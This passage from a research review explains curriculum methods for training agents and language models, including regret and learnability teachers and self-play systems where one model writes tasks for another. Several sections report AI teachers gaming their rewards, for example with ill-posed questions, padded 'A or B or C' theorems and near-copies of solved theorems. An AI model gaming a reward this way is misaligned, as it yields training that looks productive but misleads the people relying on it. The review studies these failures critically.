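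2. Start a new buffer. For each candidate level, repeat the student's actions on the levels in the earlier buffers and compare what it sees.
3. Reject the candidate if its whole episode matches one from an earlier buffer. Otherwise, admit it if its regret is high enough.
4. Update the student only on the parts of an episode that differ from the earlier levels.
5. Start another buffer after the same number of iterations, until reaching a preset total.

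Step 2 compares play instead of layout because a check for duplicate layouts would let every T-maze through. Each T-maze in the experiments has a randomly drawn boundary, so no two are the same level, although they all play identically.

ReMiDi used four buffers of 256 levels in the mazes and two buffers in the other large experiments. It trains one network throughout, so later updates could in principle disrupt behaviour learned in an earlier round. The paper suggests periodically training on old buffers to prevent this, but its experiments did not do so.

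### Results when the teacher knows the regret

Beukman and colleagues gave the teacher exact regret wherever they could calculate it, so that inaccurate regret estimates could not explain the results. They began with six one-step levels, each with two actions. The correct action earned 0.1, 0.7 or 1, depending on the level, and the wrong one lost the same amount. When each level had its own observation, ordinary minimax regret training reached zero regret on all six.

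They then paired the levels so that the two levels in each pair shared observations but had opposite correct actions. In one of the three pairs, both levels are worth 1, and the worst-case regret can't fall below 1. The other two pairs each combine a level worth 0.7 with one worth 0.1, and their worst-case regret can fall to 0.175 if the student usually picks the action that suits the more valuable level. The regret teacher soon stopped choosing these two pairs, and the student never reached the best result on them. ReMiDi reached the best result on all three pairs.

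In the maze experiment, each newly generated level had a 50% chance of being a T-maze. Robust PLR eventually replayed almost nothing but T-mazes, and its students did poorly on the standard test mazes. ReMiDi replayed T-mazes at first but then rejected them in favor of ordinary mazes, and its students solved more of the test mazes.

A variation of the experiment replaced the T-mazes with blindfold levels, in which the student's view is blank. Robust PLR again trained almost entirely on these levels, and ReMiDi again did better, but Robust PLR's students still solved many of the test mazes. A level with high irreducible regret can evidently teach something useful, perhaps because a blind student has to learn a systematic way of searching. The T-maze is an extreme case because it ends after one move, which leaves little to learn.

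The next game had 64 levers, one of them correct. On some levels the student could see which one, and a correct choice earned 1 and a wrong one −1. On the others the answer was hidden, and the rewards were 10 and −10. A random guess on a hidden level earns about −9.7 on average, while a policy that happens to pick the right lever earns 10, so the regret is about 19.7. Regret on a visible level can't exceed 2. Students trained with ReMiDi and Robust PLR both found the hidden lever about 1 time in 64, the best possible rate. Both methods' policies satisfy minimax regret, but when the correct lever was visible, ReMiDi's students always pulled it, while Robust PLR's students failed because they had almost never trained on visible levels.

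The last test used four simulated robots. In some levels the robot had to walk while the level distorted its movements. In the others it had to guess an arbitrary action for a reward of 10,000 or −10,000. These are the average returns for walking without distortion, over ten runs:

| Robot | Robust PLR | Minimax teacher | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
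| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

These differences are large, but the researchers designed the tests to produce them. Guessing levels made up a large share of the available levels, and the rewards made their regret far larger than that of any other level. They were also easy to recognize, since the lever and robot students receive a signal that marks them. The results confirm that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but they are little guide to how ReMiDi would do on a task that wasn't designed for it.

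Beukman and colleagues call ReMiDi a proof of concept. The algorithm must check whether a trajectory could have occurred in an earlier set of levels. They could do this exactly only because their environments are deterministic. For random environments, they suggest making the random seed part of the level or learning a model that estimates how likely each trajectory is. The guarantees also assume that every round reaches equilibrium, but the implementation stops each round after a fixed time. Covering every level could take as many rounds as there are levels.

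### False beliefs about hidden facts

Hidden facts cause problems even when the teacher doesn't get stuck. A student that can't observe something has to rely on how common it was in training, and an adaptive teacher changes how common things are. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car and black ice. A teacher that concentrates on icy roads because they are hard may produce a car that drives very slowly in fine weather.

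This happens only with facts that the student can't work out from what it has seen. The researchers call these facts aleatoric, a statistical term for uncertainty that more experience doesn't remove. Walls that the student can see aren't aleatoric, so training on extra walls doesn't mislead it.

One test of the effect used a game where the student crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is right in 70% of levels and the banana in the other 30%. A correct apple earns 3 and a correct banana earns 10, but nothing in the level shows which fruit is right. Always eating the apple averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and always eating the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the student should choose the banana.

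A regret teacher gives a banana-eating student levels where the apple is correct, then reverses when the student switches. The exact minimax regret policy would eat the banana 10 times in 13, for an average return of about 2.8, only a small loss. But training never settled on this policy, and the correct fruit in Robust PLR's levels kept switching back and forth. Its students did worse than those trained by domain randomization, whose average return levelled off at about 1.

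Jiang and colleagues fixed this by having the program draw the correct fruit at its true frequency, while the teacher still chose the rooms. With this change, which they call naive grounding, students learned to cross more rooms and to choose the banana.

Naive grounding is less suitable for driving, because if ice is rare the student hardly ever practises on it. Their fuller method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects what the student learns from them:

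1. The student drives on a replayed track, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. At each step, the program calculates how likely ice is on the remaining track, given its true frequency and the tiles driven so far.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed and redraws the unvisited tiles with that probability.
4. The program applies the student's action in the second simulator and trains the student on the reward and next state that result.

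In the experiment, the average share of icy tiles was 1 in 16, but it varied from track to track. After ten tiles, four of them icy, the calculation raises the expected share to 5 in 26, or about 19%. The student therefore practises in situations that icy tracks produce, without learning to expect that ice is common everywhere.

The researchers trained each method ten times and tested the students on Formula 1 circuits:

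| Ice on the test circuits | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At the true frequency of ice, naive grounding did as well as SAMPLR. SAMPLR did better on much icier circuits, though no method performed well once most of the track was ice. SAMPLR also took 42 hours per run, compared with 24 for the others.

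Robust PLR made the opposite error from the one in the crawling car example. Its students saw less ice than those trained on random tracks, probably because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and so leave more room for regret. So a designer can't safely assume that a regret-based teacher will overrepresent hazards.

SAMPLR needs a simulator that can jump to any given state and the true frequency of the hidden fact. If the designer's estimate of that frequency is biased, the student inherits the bias. SAMPLR also assumes that the teacher continues to use every kind of level that occurs in reality. As Beukman and colleagues point out, a stagnating teacher breaks this assumption by dropping ordinary mazes altogether.

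ReMiDi brings those mazes back but doesn't correct the student's beliefs. If the goal were on the left in 90% of real T-mazes, always going left would average 0.8, whereas a ReMiDi student would keep choosing each side equally often and average 0. Whether this matters depends on whether the designer knows and trusts the 90% figure.

### How common the problem is

Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that irreducible regret has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Standard mazes do contain some irreducible regret, because two mazes can look the same at the first fork. But a wrong turn that adds 20 steps each way lowers the return by only about 0.14 under the usual 250-step rule, while failing an easy maze can lower it by more than 0.9. A regret-maximizing teacher therefore has higher-regret levels to choose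 until the student solves nearly all of them.

The other reason they give is that existing methods measure regret imperfectly. This is less reassuring, because the common estimates do register regret in a T-maze. If a student is guessing and correctly estimates the value as 0, maximum Monte Carlo gives the maze a score of 1, its true regret, on every attempt after the first correct guess. Positive value loss gives 1 after a correct guess and 0 after a wrong one.

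PAIRED's estimate can fail in the same way. If both students guess on each of four attempts, the antagonist's best result is 0.875 on average and the protagonist's mean result is 0, so the teacher's expected reward is 0.875. Stagnation has been rare mainly because the benchmarks contain few levels like these. It becomes more likely in tasks with important hidden facts, such as driving on ice that the camera can't detect.

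### Coin flips and learnability

Learnability sampling, which ranks levels by p(1 − p) instead of regret, looks even more vulnerable. A student that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, so the maze gets the maximum score of 0.25, and training cannot lower it. If half of all random levels were T-mazes, they could fill nearly the whole list of selected levels. The version that Rutherford and colleagues used in Minigrid would limit the damage, because half of each training batch consists of random levels.

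The student may also escape the T-mazes if it stops guessing. If it always goes left, its success rate is 1 in one T-maze and 0 in the other, so both have a learnability of 0. Learnability doesn't push the student back toward guessing, because the score is q(1 − q) in both mazes and the teacher has no reason to favour the side that the student neglects. A regret teacher would choose that side, since the regret there is 2. A student trained on learnability could drift to one side, and the teacher would then stop choosing the T-mazes. This is only a prediction, because Rutherford and colleagues did not test their method on such levels.

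But when the randomness is in the level itself, as with a door that opens at random half the time, the success rate stays at 0.5 whatever the student does. Rutherford and colleagues exclude these cases by limiting their method to deterministic levels.

The formula's original version can handle them. Tzannetos, Gomes Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rank tasks by

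p × (p* − p)

where p* is the best success rate that any policy can achieve on the task. For the random door, p and p* are both 0.5, so the score is 0. The familiar p(1 − p) is the special case where p* is 1. But a policy that always goes left solves the left-hand T-maze every time, so p* is 1 there and the guessing student still gives that maze the top score. To avoid this, p* would have to come from a single policy that plays both mazes. Like regret, the formula also depends on a best result that the teacher usually doesn't know.

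Tracking whether the student is improving avoids the need for p*. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) trains a student on Minecraft tasks and measures learning progress as the difference between a fast and a slow running average of the success rate on each task. Both averages stay at about 0.5 for a coin-flip task, so its progress is close to 0 and the teacher chooses it less often. But the teacher needs a history of attempts at the same task, which a newly generated maze doesn't have. A task that the student has never solved also shows no progress.

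Teachers that predict success rates instead of measuring them face another version of the problem. *Goldilocks RL* (2026), a method for choosing reasoning questions, points out that a predicted rate near 1/2 may come from a predictor that can't tell very easy questions from very hard ones. In the T-mazes, the always-left student has true success rates of 1 and 0, but a predictor that can't see the goal would estimate 0.5 for both. *Goldilocks RL* therefore trains its predictor on how much results vary over repeated attempts at each question. For this student, that variation would be zero in either maze.

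## Language models that write tasks for other models

A language model can also be the teacher, writing maths questions, short programs, theorems or the code of a game level. The student is usually another language model or the same one in a second role, but it can be a game-playing agent. Papers call the teacher a proposer, challenger or conjecturer, and the student a solver.

Most of these systems repeat the same steps. The teacher writes a task, often with a few earlier ones as examples. A program checks what can be checked automatically, such as whether the task's code runs. The student then attempts the task several times, and a grader compares each answer with an answer key. The student earns reward for matching the key, and the teacher's reward depends on how often the student does so.

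Like a maze, a written task can be trivial or unsolvable. It can also be ill-posed, with contradictory conditions or a question that has several reasonable answers. The answer key can also be wrong, a problem that doesn't arise in mazes because the simulator determines whether the student has reached the goal. A wrong key does more damage than an unsolvable maze because it trains the student to give the wrong answer instead of the right one.

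### Absolute Zero and answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoided wrong keys by building every task from a Python program. One language model plays both roles. Each task has a program, an input and an output, and the student has to work out whichever part is missing:

- the output, given the program and the input
- an input that produces a given output
- the program, given examples of inputs and outputs and a short description

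The computer runs the program to get the output instead of taking it from the teacher, much as Alice in asymmetric self-play had to do each task before setting it for Bob. When the student has to find an input, any input that produces the right output is accepted.

A program must run without errors, return something and avoid listed packages that could harm the system. It must also give the same output on two runs, which rules out most programs that use random numbers, though one that returns a random 0 or 1 would still pass half the time.

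If p is the student's success rate on a task, the teacher's reward for a valid task is

teacher's reward = 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise

The teacher loses a point if its proposal fails the checks. The reward is highest for tasks that the student almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the teacher receives 0.875 if the student succeeds once and 0.5 if it succeeds four times.

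A task can pass every check and still teach very little. Suppose a program scrambles its input with long arithmetic and prints whether one middle digit of the result is odd. The output is always the same for a given input, but a student that can't follow the arithmetic will guess right about half the time, as it would in a T-maze, so the teacher earns a reward of about 0.5.

Without any human-written problems, this training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-collected problems scored 48.6%. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests resembling the training tasks, the two larger models were still improving after 200 training steps, while the smallest had levelled off.

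These scores don't show how much of the student's improvement came from the teacher's reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the training with and without that reward. Coding accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.9% when both roles learned, and to 55.0% when only the student's role did. On maths, the student-only version scored slightly higher, at 48.0% compared with 47.7%. That version had only one training run, and its proposals still changed because the two roles share a network. Even so, most of the gain seems to come from practising on valid tasks, and little from the teacher's reward.

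### R-Zero and answers by majority vote

Most maths questions in ordinary language don't come with a program that computes the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote among the student's own answers as the answer key. The teacher and student start as copies of the same model and then train separately, in alternating rounds.

The student answers each question ten times. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one, the teacher's reward is

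teacher's reward = 1 − 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|

The reward is highest when half the answers agree. It is lower if the question resembles others in the same batch, and 0 if the question is in the wrong format. After updating the teacher, the program generates 8,000 questions and keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The student then trains on these questions, treating the majority answer as correct.

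This formula looks like a measure of difficulty, but p̂ is a rate of agreement, and nothing in the calculation refers to a correct answer. Take this question: "A rectangle has sides of 3 and 8 and a perimeter of 20. What is its area?" No such rectangle exists, since sides of 3 and 8 give a perimeter of 22. A student that uses the two sides answers 24. One that uses the perimeter and the shorter side answers 21. If the ten answers split evenly, the teacher earns the maximum reward:

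| Question | Student's ten answers | p̂ | Teacher's reward | Used for training | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory rectangle | 24 five times, 21 five times | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes | 24 or 21 |
| Hard but valid | right five times, five different mistakes | 0.5 | 1.0 | yes | right |
| Valid, with a tempting mistake | right four times, the same mistake six times | 0.6 | 0.8 | yes | wrong |
| Easy | right ten times | 1.0 | 0 | no | right |
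| Far too hard | ten different answers | 0.1 | 0.2 | no | meaningless |

The student then trains on the rectangle question with, say, 24 as the answer key. Because the key is fixed, unlike a door that opens at random, the student can learn to answer 24 every time. Agreement then rises to 1 and the question stops earning reward, as it would if the student had mastered a hard problem.

*Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, criticizes R-Zero's reward because it measures only how uncertain the student is. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) instead rewards the teacher when several students disagree, to steer it toward harder questions. But several students could also disagree about the rectangle, so this reward would not necessarily exclude ill-posed questions.

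### Falling label accuracy

Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers against those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter student and its average score on maths benchmarks. The last two columns are for a version in which one network played both roles.

| Round | Maths score | Correct keys, judged by GPT-4o | Correct keys, judged by Gemini | Maths score, one network | Correct keys, one network |
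|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

The student started at 42.6, so it gained 6.5 points before declining in the fourth round. The questions did get harder, as the student from the first round matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first round's questions but only 47% of the third round's. Harder questions also made the student's majority vote less reliable, and by the third round about half the answer keys were wrong, as judged by Gemini. This may understate the problem, because GPT-4o and Gemini would also give an answer to the impossible rectangle.

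The evidence that wrong keys cause the decline is mixed. A student with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its keys were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter student was still improving in the third round, when 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also reduces variety and reinforces the model's existing biases.

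Without filtering by agreement, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7. The filter removes questions on which the student's answers vary widely, and many of those are probably ambiguous. But it keeps an ill-posed question if the student's answers are split between two readings of it.

### What different verifiers can exclude

Another way to get a key is to take it from an existing text. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave the teacher a document and had it write a question whose answer appears there. The student has to answer without seeing the document. The teacher's reward depends on the variance of the student's results, v = p(1 − p):

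teacher's reward = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

The reward is 1 when the student succeeds half the time and about 0.04 when it always succeeds or always fails. An invalid question earns −0.1, but "valid" means only that the program can read the question and answer in the required format.

Some of the questions have four answer options, which the teacher may be able to exploit. If a question makes no sense without the document and the student guesses right twice in eight attempts, v is 0.1875 and the teacher receives a reward of 0.82. The document makes the answer key more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that the question contains enough information to work out the answer.

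Liu and colleagues trained for 640 rounds and reported steady progress. An early version of the student answered 55% of an early teacher's questions correctly but only 35% of a later teacher's. Later students reached 85% on the early teacher's questions. The drop to 35% could mean that the later teacher's questions were harder or that more of them were unanswerable. The benchmark results are better evidence of progress because the benchmark answers don't come from the teacher. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 35.8% to 44.9%, and the method did better than R-Zero and Absolute Zero on all four models tested.

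A proof checker such as Lean can replace the answer key for theorems. It verifies each step of a proof, so a student can't earn reward for a false statement. But it accepts contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. A theorem about the impossible rectangle could state that its area is 24, 21 or 1,000, and the student could prove all three.

Human-written problems with reference answers avoid many of these faults, but collections of them need checking too. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with 5,000 theorems that a program had translated into Lean, mostly from existing maths problems. They removed those that a language model judged impossible because of translation errors, which left 3,323.

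| Source of the answer | Ill-posed tasks | Unsolvable tasks | Wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | excludes some, when answers scatter | excludes some, when answers scatter | doesn't exclude them |
| Running code | excludes crashes and most outputs that vary | excludes them, since every program has an output | excludes them if the output never varies |
| Proof checker | accepts contradictory assumptions | gives no reward for false statements | excludes them |
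| Source document | doesn't exclude them | doesn't exclude questions that need the document | excludes many, though the teacher can misread the text |
| Human reference answers | excludes most | excludes most | excludes most |

None of these methods detects trivial tasks, so every system also needs the student's success rate. The teacher's reward can combine the separate checks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) generates optimization problems and multiplies scores for validity, correct code and the problem's structure, so an invalid problem gets no reward, however good its structure.

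### Training without a validity check

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Survive or Collapse* whether a good reward could make up for a missing check on the tasks. Their student had to predict the output of Python programs, as in Absolute Zero. They admitted either only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or every program that parsed.

They also varied both rewards. The student earned reward either for giving the true output or for agreeing with its other answers. The teacher's reward depended on either the true output or the output the teacher claimed. The table gives final accuracy on Python tasks and on tasks in a small artificial language whose programs always have one clear output. The model started at about 0.14 on the Python tasks and about 0.53 on the artificial language.

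| Key for the teacher's reward | Student's reward | Python, with check | Python, no check | Artificial language, with check | Artificial language, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true output | true output | 0.71 | 0.002 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| true output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| claimed output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| claimed output | true output | – | 0.006 | – | 0.58 |

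Without the check, a student rewarded for agreement among its own answers learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Within about 200 steps, its agreement was close to 100% and its accuracy was close to zero. With the check, even this reward worked, although the student was never told which answers were correct.

Rewarding the true output didn't prevent the Python runs from failing either. The teacher filled the training set with programs whose output depended on side effects or on the arbitrary order in which Python stores some data. Such programs can't exist in the artificial language, where the student roughly kept its starting accuracy.

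Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is sufficient without the check, but their teacher's reward was 1 − p, which, like a minimax teacher's reward, is highest for tasks the student never solves. Absolute Zero's rule would have given no reward for those tasks. It would still have given a high reward for an ambiguous program whose output the student matched once by luck, so the rule might have slowed the collapse without preventing it.

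When a check lets through some of the tasks that fail it, test scores may not show the damage at first. With the agreement reward, letting through 5% of the failed tasks widened the gap between the student's agreement and its true accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate Python tests didn't collapse until 40% of them got through.

### Valid theorems that teach very little

A task can also be useless even when it is well-posed, solvable, moderately hard and correctly graded, as Bailey and colleagues found in Lean. Their teacher is given a theorem that the student hasn't yet proved and writes an easier, related one. The teacher's reward is zero if the student never proves the new theorem or if the student's success rate on it, p, is among the top 30% in the batch. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − p.

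With this reward alone, the teacher eventually wrote theorems with conclusions of the form "A or B or C". More than 80% of its theorems took this form, compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Proving any one part proves the whole statement, so the difficulty probably lay in finding the right part, with little new mathematics to learn. The student had more solvable theorems to train on than before, but they didn't help it prove more of the targets.

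The remedy was a third copy of the model, called the Guide, which scores each theorem for relevance to its target and for clarity. The teacher's reward is the product of this score and the original reward. With the Guide, the teacher's theorems stayed close to the targets in length and form. From fitted curves, Bailey and colleagues predict that the student would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is small, given that the fitted values varied by up to 1.1 points when they left out some of the data.

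A teacher that was kept fixed did worse than the one that drifted into writing long theorems, because the student soon mastered the fixed teacher's limited range of tasks. A teacher trained without target theorems or the Guide gave no improvement over ordinary training. Choosing relevant tasks therefore mattered more than preventing ugly ones.

The Guide also depends on people noticing the faults first. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after reading the theorems from a long trial run and identifying their faults. They expect a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports a similar problem in tasks about using software tools. Smaller models occasionally wrote tasks that passed the automatic checks but trained the student poorly, and the added coherence checks could miss subtle cases.

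The student can also deprive the teacher of reward. With one common training algorithm, the student in Lean became so predictable that it either always proved a given theorem or never did. Nearly every theorem then gave the teacher no reward, much as PAIRED's teacher gets no signal when its two students always tie.

### Rewards for measured improvement

Success rates can't tell a useful hard task from a useless one, so some researchers reward the teacher for what the student learns. SOAR, a 2026 method by Shobhita Sundaram and colleagues, trains a copy of the student on a group of new tasks and tests it on a fixed set of reference problems:

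teacher's reward = accuracy after training on the group − accuracy before

Training on an impossible or wrongly graded task should not improve the student. The drawback is the amount of extra training required. *CompassPlay* includes a reimplementation of SOAR in which each step needed 16 short training runs, and all 64 tasks in a group received the same reward. Twenty steps took 109 GPU-hours, and the student's coding accuracy fell. This was a single run with several changes to the original recipe, so it is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it can work.

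*CompassPlay* estimates the improvement without the extra training. A task's gradient, g, gives the direction in which training on it would change the student's parameters. If g_ref is the gradient for the reference problems and η is a small step size, then

expected improvement ≈ η × (g · g_ref)

The dot product is large when the two directions match. The method divides out the lengths of the gradients so that a task can't score well just by having a large one:

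teacher's reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖)

The reward applies only to tasks that the student solves sometimes but not always. With 32 maths problems as the reference set, students trained on generated coding tasks scored 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on maths than with Absolute Zero's reward, averaged over three runs.

In Lean, the same reward produced a new kind of degenerate task, a near copy of a theorem that the student had already proved. The teacher received such a theorem, and its proof supplied the reference gradient, so the surest way to match the gradient was to submit the theorem again. By the 75th round, 96% of eligible proposals were near copies, many with only the names changed. The usual difficulty reward produced almost no copies.

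Multiplying the reward by a novelty score cut the copying to below 0.5%. With this change, the student matched the difficulty reward's final result using 40% less computing time, though after 150 rounds it had proved only slightly more theorems (2,031, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward). Each method had one run in Lean. In the coding experiment, the teacher never saw the reference problems, so it had nothing to copy.

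### A regret score for preference training

Many requests to a language model, such as one for advice or a story, have no single right answer. In preference training, a reward model that predicts human preferences scores the student's responses. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, used these scores to estimate regret in a method called eva:

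regret ≈ (highest score among the responses) − (average score)

For training on responses generated in advance, they subtract the lowest score instead of the average. The version that subtracts the average is the formula Dennis and colleagues used for their population of students, with several responses from one model in place of several students. A prompt scores 0 if all its responses are equally good or all are equally bad.

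The teacher samples prompts with high estimated regret and has a language model rewrite them, much as ACCEL edits stored mazes. It isn't trained to maximize regret directly, which Ye and colleagues warn could make training unstable. This also removes the risk that the teacher learns to write degenerate prompts for reward, but the selection still relies on the reward model. If that model scores two equally good responses differently, the difference counts as regret, and the student also trains on the mistaken preference.

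Ye and colleagues treated the reward model as correct and measured the results on separate benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests, the win rate of a model with 9 billion parameters rose from 51.6% to 60.1% with one training algorithm and from 52.6% to 62.4% with another. The rewritten prompts were therefore useful overall, but we can't tell from these gains how many were ambiguous or wrongly scored.

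### Game levels written as code

When a language model writes code for a game, the simulator can again be used to check whether the student succeeded. Mitsides and colleagues did this with a method called Dreaming in Code in Craftax, a survival game in which they added a goal to each training level. The model writes a Python program that sets the terrain and the student's starting equipment, and it can also change rules such as how much damage an enemy does.

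The language model isn't trained during this process. It receives a description of an earlier level and the student's results on that level and in the full game. The program chooses the earlier level from those that the student solves at least half the time, using learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. The program excludes a level once the student solves any variation of it at least 25% of the time, so the language model keeps trying new variations until that happens.

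Before training, the student plays each new level briefly, and the program discards code that crashes. This check doesn't show whether the goal is reachable, so an impossible level can enter training once. Because its success rate is 0, it is unlikely to return and can't be used as the basis for new levels.

Over eight training runs, students trained this way earned an average return of 48.6 in unseen Craftax worlds, compared with 41.6 for the best alternative, ordinary training without a curriculum. They made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15%, and defeated an enemy called the gnome warrior in 15% of episodes. Students trained with the other methods never defeated it. Domain randomization, PLR and learnability sampling did no better than ordinary training, but they could choose only among random terrains and couldn't change the rules or starting equipment.

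Further tests separate the effect of writing code from the effect of adapting it to the student:

| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 |
| Earlier level chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Smaller language model (80 billion parameters instead of 235 billion) | 45.9 |
| Smallest language model (30 billion) | 44.4 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.8 |
| Language model sees no earlier levels or results | 41.1 |

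Writing levels without information about the student gave no advantage over ordinary training. Choosing the earlier level by learnability rather than at random made a fairly small difference to the average return but a large difference on the hardest skills. With random choice, students defeated the gnome warrior in only 0.6% of episodes.

Mitsides and colleagues also report that the average success rate on training levels stayed near 0.5, which they take as a sign that difficulty kept pace with the student. However, a mix of trivial levels and ones the student always fails, like the random levels in JaxNav, could produce the same average. The gains in the full game are stronger evidence that many of the levels were useful.

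The method also shares the weakness of p(1 − p) on levels that depend on chance, because each program generates a new layout every episode. Mitsides and colleagues expect such levels to be uncommon because the goals they use depend mainly on skill, and they suggest also tracking learning progress.
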